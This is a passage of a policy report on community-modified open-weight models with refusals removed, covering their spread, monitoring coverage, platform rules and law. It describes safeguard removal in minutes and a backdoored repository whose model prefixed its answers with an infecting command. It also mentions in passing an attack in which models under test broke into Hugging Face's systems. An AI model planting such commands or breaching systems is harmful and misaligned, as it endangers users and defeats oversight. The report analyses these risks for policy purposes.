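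These shares overstate community modification because a developer's own chat model counts as derived if it started from the developer's own base model. They also include image and speech models, and only about a fifth of downloads in 2025 were of models that generate text. Still, the figures show that people often use a model at least one step removed from the version its first developer trained. Three organisations that mainly repackage models for easier use received over 22% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025.

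Downloads are also a poor measure of use. Some software automatically downloads a model every time it runs a test, and an hourly test adds 8,760 downloads a year even if nobody uses the model. But a host can download a model once and use it to answer a million prompts. Longpre and colleagues limited the effect of automated downloads by counting at most one download per user per day, and for many comparisons they ignored downloads of models more than a year old. They still describe downloads as only a proxy for use. The tool author's 13 million downloads are weaker evidence because the Financial Times did not report how he counted them.

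Labels are also unreliable. According to 10a Labs, Sokhansanj (2025) studied 8,608 unguarded models and found that they complied with only 74.1% of unsafe requests. Even when a model complies, its answer can be inaccurate.

A repository can also contain malicious content that its label doesn't disclose. ixbt.com, a Russian technology site, reported in November 2026 that Düzgün, a security specialist, had scanned 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face and found five with malicious content, which people had downloaded 2,428 times. In the case he examined most closely, the model worked normally, but hidden instructions made it begin its answers with a command that would infect the user's computer if run. A model's resistance to harmful requests does not protect the user from this, because the request may be harmless. A monitor could catch the command in the answer if its operator had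 set it up to look for one. Five is a tiny number of repositories, but it includes only what this scan could detect.

Applications built on these models give a little more evidence of what people use them for. 10a Labs searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an unguarded model. Chatbots made up 37%, while cybersecurity tools and document processing made up 16% each. GPT-5 or a similar automated step appears to have sorted these applications too, and it labelled 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. That category includes programs for fraud and malware, but also any designed for hacking, which could include tools that companies use to test their own defences. The count covers what programmers published and doesn't measure use, so one popular malicious program could do more harm than hundreds that nobody runs.

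The growth in applications also began before the automated removal tool appeared. Programmers published about 30 such applications a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025, and the growth accelerated from mid-2025. 10a Labs connects this to Ollama, a program and registry that makes it easy to run open models at home. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but open models also became more capable during this period, which could have had the same effect. The number of applications may therefore depend more on ease of use than on how many unguarded models are available.

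### How much use a monitor reaches

No study has measured what share of the use of community-modified models passes through a monitor. If h is the share of use that goes through a host, and m is the share of hosted use that the host screens, then:

$$\text{monitor coverage of use}=h\times m$$

If 60% of use went through hosts and they screened half of it, screening would cover 30% of all use. A monitor that caught 90% of the harmful prompts it screened would then catch 27% of all harmful prompts, provided that harmful use was distributed like other use. Screening probably covers a smaller share of harmful use, because someone with a harmful aim has a reason to choose a host without screening or to run the model privately.

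The published data give little information about h. Of the applications that 10a Labs found, 43% mention Ollama in their documentation and 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. Such applications usually run on the user's own machine, which suggests a good deal of private use. About 110 others connect to the messaging service Telegram, where whoever runs the chatbot acts as the host and can read the messages. But these figures don't measure how many prompts each application handles, and one busy hosted service could handle more than all of these applications together.

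There is slightly more evidence about m, and it is discouraging. Featherless (2026), a company that hosts community models, states that it neither logs nor stores the prompts and answers that pass through its API. It could still block harmful text as it arrives, but without stored records it can't check an account's history for harm spread over several requests.

Another host sells access to modified models, such as a version of GLM-5.3 that it altered to remove refusals. SC Media (2026) reported in September that the company offers a moderation layer in which customers set their own rules, and that it was working on ways to prevent violence but did not yet have robust identity checks. Because customers set the rules, the moderation layer can protect their own users but does not stop a customer who wants harmful answers. The company's website advertises that it retains no data by default.

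These two companies sell unguarded models as a product, so they probably screen less than general hosting companies do. A hosted model may therefore not be monitored. According to Clubic's *Après l'attaque par des agents IA*, Hugging Face's new security service, Nightwatch, watches business customers' accounts for signs of a break-in, such as a private dataset suddenly becoming public. It does not screen what people ask the models they have downloaded.

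The evidence on private use is only anecdotal. WXXI News cites people on X who said they had used unguarded models to make pornography, a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used one to research a bombing, and a forum user who wanted help with scam calls. These reports show that some people seek out these models for harmful purposes. However, they come only from people who chose to discuss their use, and boasts in extremist forums are hard to verify. Outsiders cannot count unreported use, whether harmful or not.

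### What developers say about their open models

Meta, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI publish guard models that a host or product maker can add to their open models. For modified models, it matters more whether developers train the weights to resist changes, or at least test what happens after someone changes them.

In its reply to the Financial Times, Google mentioned neither adversarial training nor prompt monitoring. It called the removal of refusals a "known technical challenge facing all open models" and pointed to rigorous internal evaluations before launch. The tool's author claimed that he had removed the refusals from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. If so, the public could learn very little from evaluations of the released version about the modified version that many people could download the same day. In the newspaper's own test, reporters removed the safeguards from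 Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware.

Meta declined to comment. A person close to the company said that it assesses the abilities of its open models before release and withholds any that pose a catastrophic risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. The statement does not make clear whether Meta assumes in this assessment that someone will remove the models' refusals.

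OpenAI has disclosed that it filtered dangerous material out of the training data for gpt-oss and tested a maliciously fine-tuned version before release. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that a model without the filtered knowledge might fail to detect malicious use. This would matter most for a model that still refuses harmful requests, since one without refusals would comply even if it detected the misuse.

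Chinese developers provide the base models for about half of new unguarded models, so their practices matter as much as those of the three companies. Toh and Jain (2026) argue in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a safety evaluation applies only to the exact version tested and is little evidence of how safe its derivatives are. This matters in practice because the repository counts show that people are using the derivatives.

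Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) examined ten leading developers in 2023. All ten published rules on permitted and prohibited uses, but only three explained how they enforced them. When people run a model privately, enforcement mostly depends on their honesty or on someone else reporting a violation.

### Platform policy

Hugging Face decides what its users may publish, but not what they do with a model after downloading it. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, summarises the rules in *Hugging Face Content Policy*. They ban sexual material involving minors and anything unlawful. Before uploading content that someone could use to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terrorist material, users must take steps to reduce that risk. Hugging Face can remove content or suspend accounts, and users can complain about its decisions.

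The company's policy, dated 10 April 2025, also lists a milder measure, "unranking", according to ConductAtlas. Unranking presumably makes a repository harder to find but leaves it available to anyone with a link. This could reduce casual use, but it would do little to stop redistributors who already follow a producer's account.

Hugging Face has long based its rules on consent, and *Announcing our new Community Policy* applies the idea to what users see and how the platform's content represents people's identities. Consent gives a clear reason to remove an image model made to depict a real person, but less guidance on a text model that answers any question, because the people it might harm depend entirely on who uses it and for what.

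Enforcement against unguarded models seems selective. Hugging Face still listed thousands of them in May 2026, but Qazinform's *Download AI models before it's too late* cites an October 2026 report that the company had removed a modified version of GLM-5.3 for breaking its content policy. The removal did not end access to such models, because the commercial host described above had been selling its own modified GLM-5.3 since September.

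Fear that models will be removed can lead people to make more copies. Qazinform describes bloggers who urged people to save open models privately in case Hugging Face closed or restricted access after its sale to the chip maker Nvidia. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, replied that the company was not going anywhere. The removal tool's developer told NPR that he was working to keep the tool available if platforms took down modified models. Announcing a ban in advance may therefore make it much less effective, because people can save copies before it begins.

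GitHub takes a more contextual approach to AI tools and considers a project's documentation, the sites it links to, and how its maintainers market and configure it. This could let GitHub distinguish a research tool from a program advertised for fraud even if both use the same model. For code that has both harmful and legitimate uses, GitHub prefers temporary restrictions during an active attack and removes content only as a last resort. The company told the Financial Times that code someone could use to develop malware has educational value and benefits security research.

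### Licences and law

Longpre and colleagues found that about 10% of model downloads in 2025 were of models whose licences include an acceptable use policy. Another 55% were of models whose licences permit open use, and 31% were of models with no documented licence. To enforce a licence's restrictions, a developer would first have to discover a violation and identify the person responsible.

European law places most duties on the provider of a general-purpose model. Toh and Jain note that the EU's AI Act presumes a model to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies another provider's model generally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

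Hardly any community modification comes near that limit. For a fixed model, the computation needed for training grows roughly in proportion to the amount of text. If a developer trained the original on 15 trillion tokens, a modifier would have to fine-tune it on about 5 trillion to cross the limit. A typical fine-tuning run uses 10 million tokens, a 500,000th of that amount. The rule is based on computation, but the experiments on harmful fine-tuning show that very little computation can remove a safeguard. The rule therefore exempts hobbyists and small firms from heavy duties, but it also exempts most producers of unguarded models.

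The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts of published files to let people report illegal content and to explain removals to the uploader, but it does not oblige them to search everything they store. A model is not obviously illegal content just because it lacks refusals, so whether it stays available depends largely on the platform's own rules. Criminal laws can still apply to what someone produces with a model.

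A 2024 US government report concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, as Toh and Jain recount. It recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor the risks and act if they grew. Much of the later evidence on unguarded models would be relevant to that judgement, though most of it concerns the supply of these models rather than the harm they cause. In April 2026, members of the House of Representatives attended a demonstration of such models, according to WXXI News.

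### The case for modification

Most reasons for modifying a model have nothing to do with refusals. Toh and Jain want to keep the most capable models closed, but they still list substantial benefits of open weights. People can adapt a model to a neglected language or a specialist field, run it without sending data to a company, reproduce research, and audit the model independently. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own computers protects its patients' privacy by avoiding outside monitoring, but this also makes misuse harder to detect.

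Models whose refusals have been deliberately removed can also have legitimate uses. Noam Schwartz, who heads the AI security company Alice and has warned about unguarded models, told NPR that they can help catch criminals and support cybersecurity research. Police could use them to simulate terrorist plots. The models can also write the harmful examples that developers need to train and test monitors. Safeguards on ordinary models sometimes hinder such work, as Egler and colleagues found when they built their auditor.

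Excessive refusals are another reason people may seek out unguarded models. For example, a security engineer may look for one if a monitor flags their harmless questions every day. SC Media reports that some cybersecurity firms value unguarded models for testing defences, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models instead.

Supporters of open models often cite the July 2026 attack in which models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Clubic reports that Hugging Face had to defend itself with an open model. A defender benefits from a model that no outside provider can switch off or restrict during an emergency. The example supports access to open weights more directly than removing refusals, because an open model may be able to help with defence with its refusals intact.

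Delangue goes further and presents open models as part of the answer to AI's risks. In Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026), he puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI close to zero. Exame notes that this is a personal estimate. He runs a company whose business depends on open models, and even if his estimate is right, it does not show how much unguarded models contribute to fraud or violence.

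The removal tool's developer objects on political grounds to a few large companies deciding what everyone may ask, and he expects that unrestricted models available only to the powerful would entrench their power. Samuel Hunter, who directs academic research at a US counterterrorism research centre, worries more about isolated people. He described unguarded models that cheerfully encouraged the idea of building a bomb, which could push someone further towards violence even if the technical advice were poor.

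Much of the disagreement concerns whether legitimate users need unguarded models that anyone can download. Toh and Jain propose giving researchers and businesses who register access to more capable models, with identity checks and usage records where the risk is higher. That could work well for a police force or an established security firm but less well for an independent researcher, and it could not offer the privacy of a model that runs on the user's own computer. It would also come too late for the small models that make up much of the current supply, because copies are already public.
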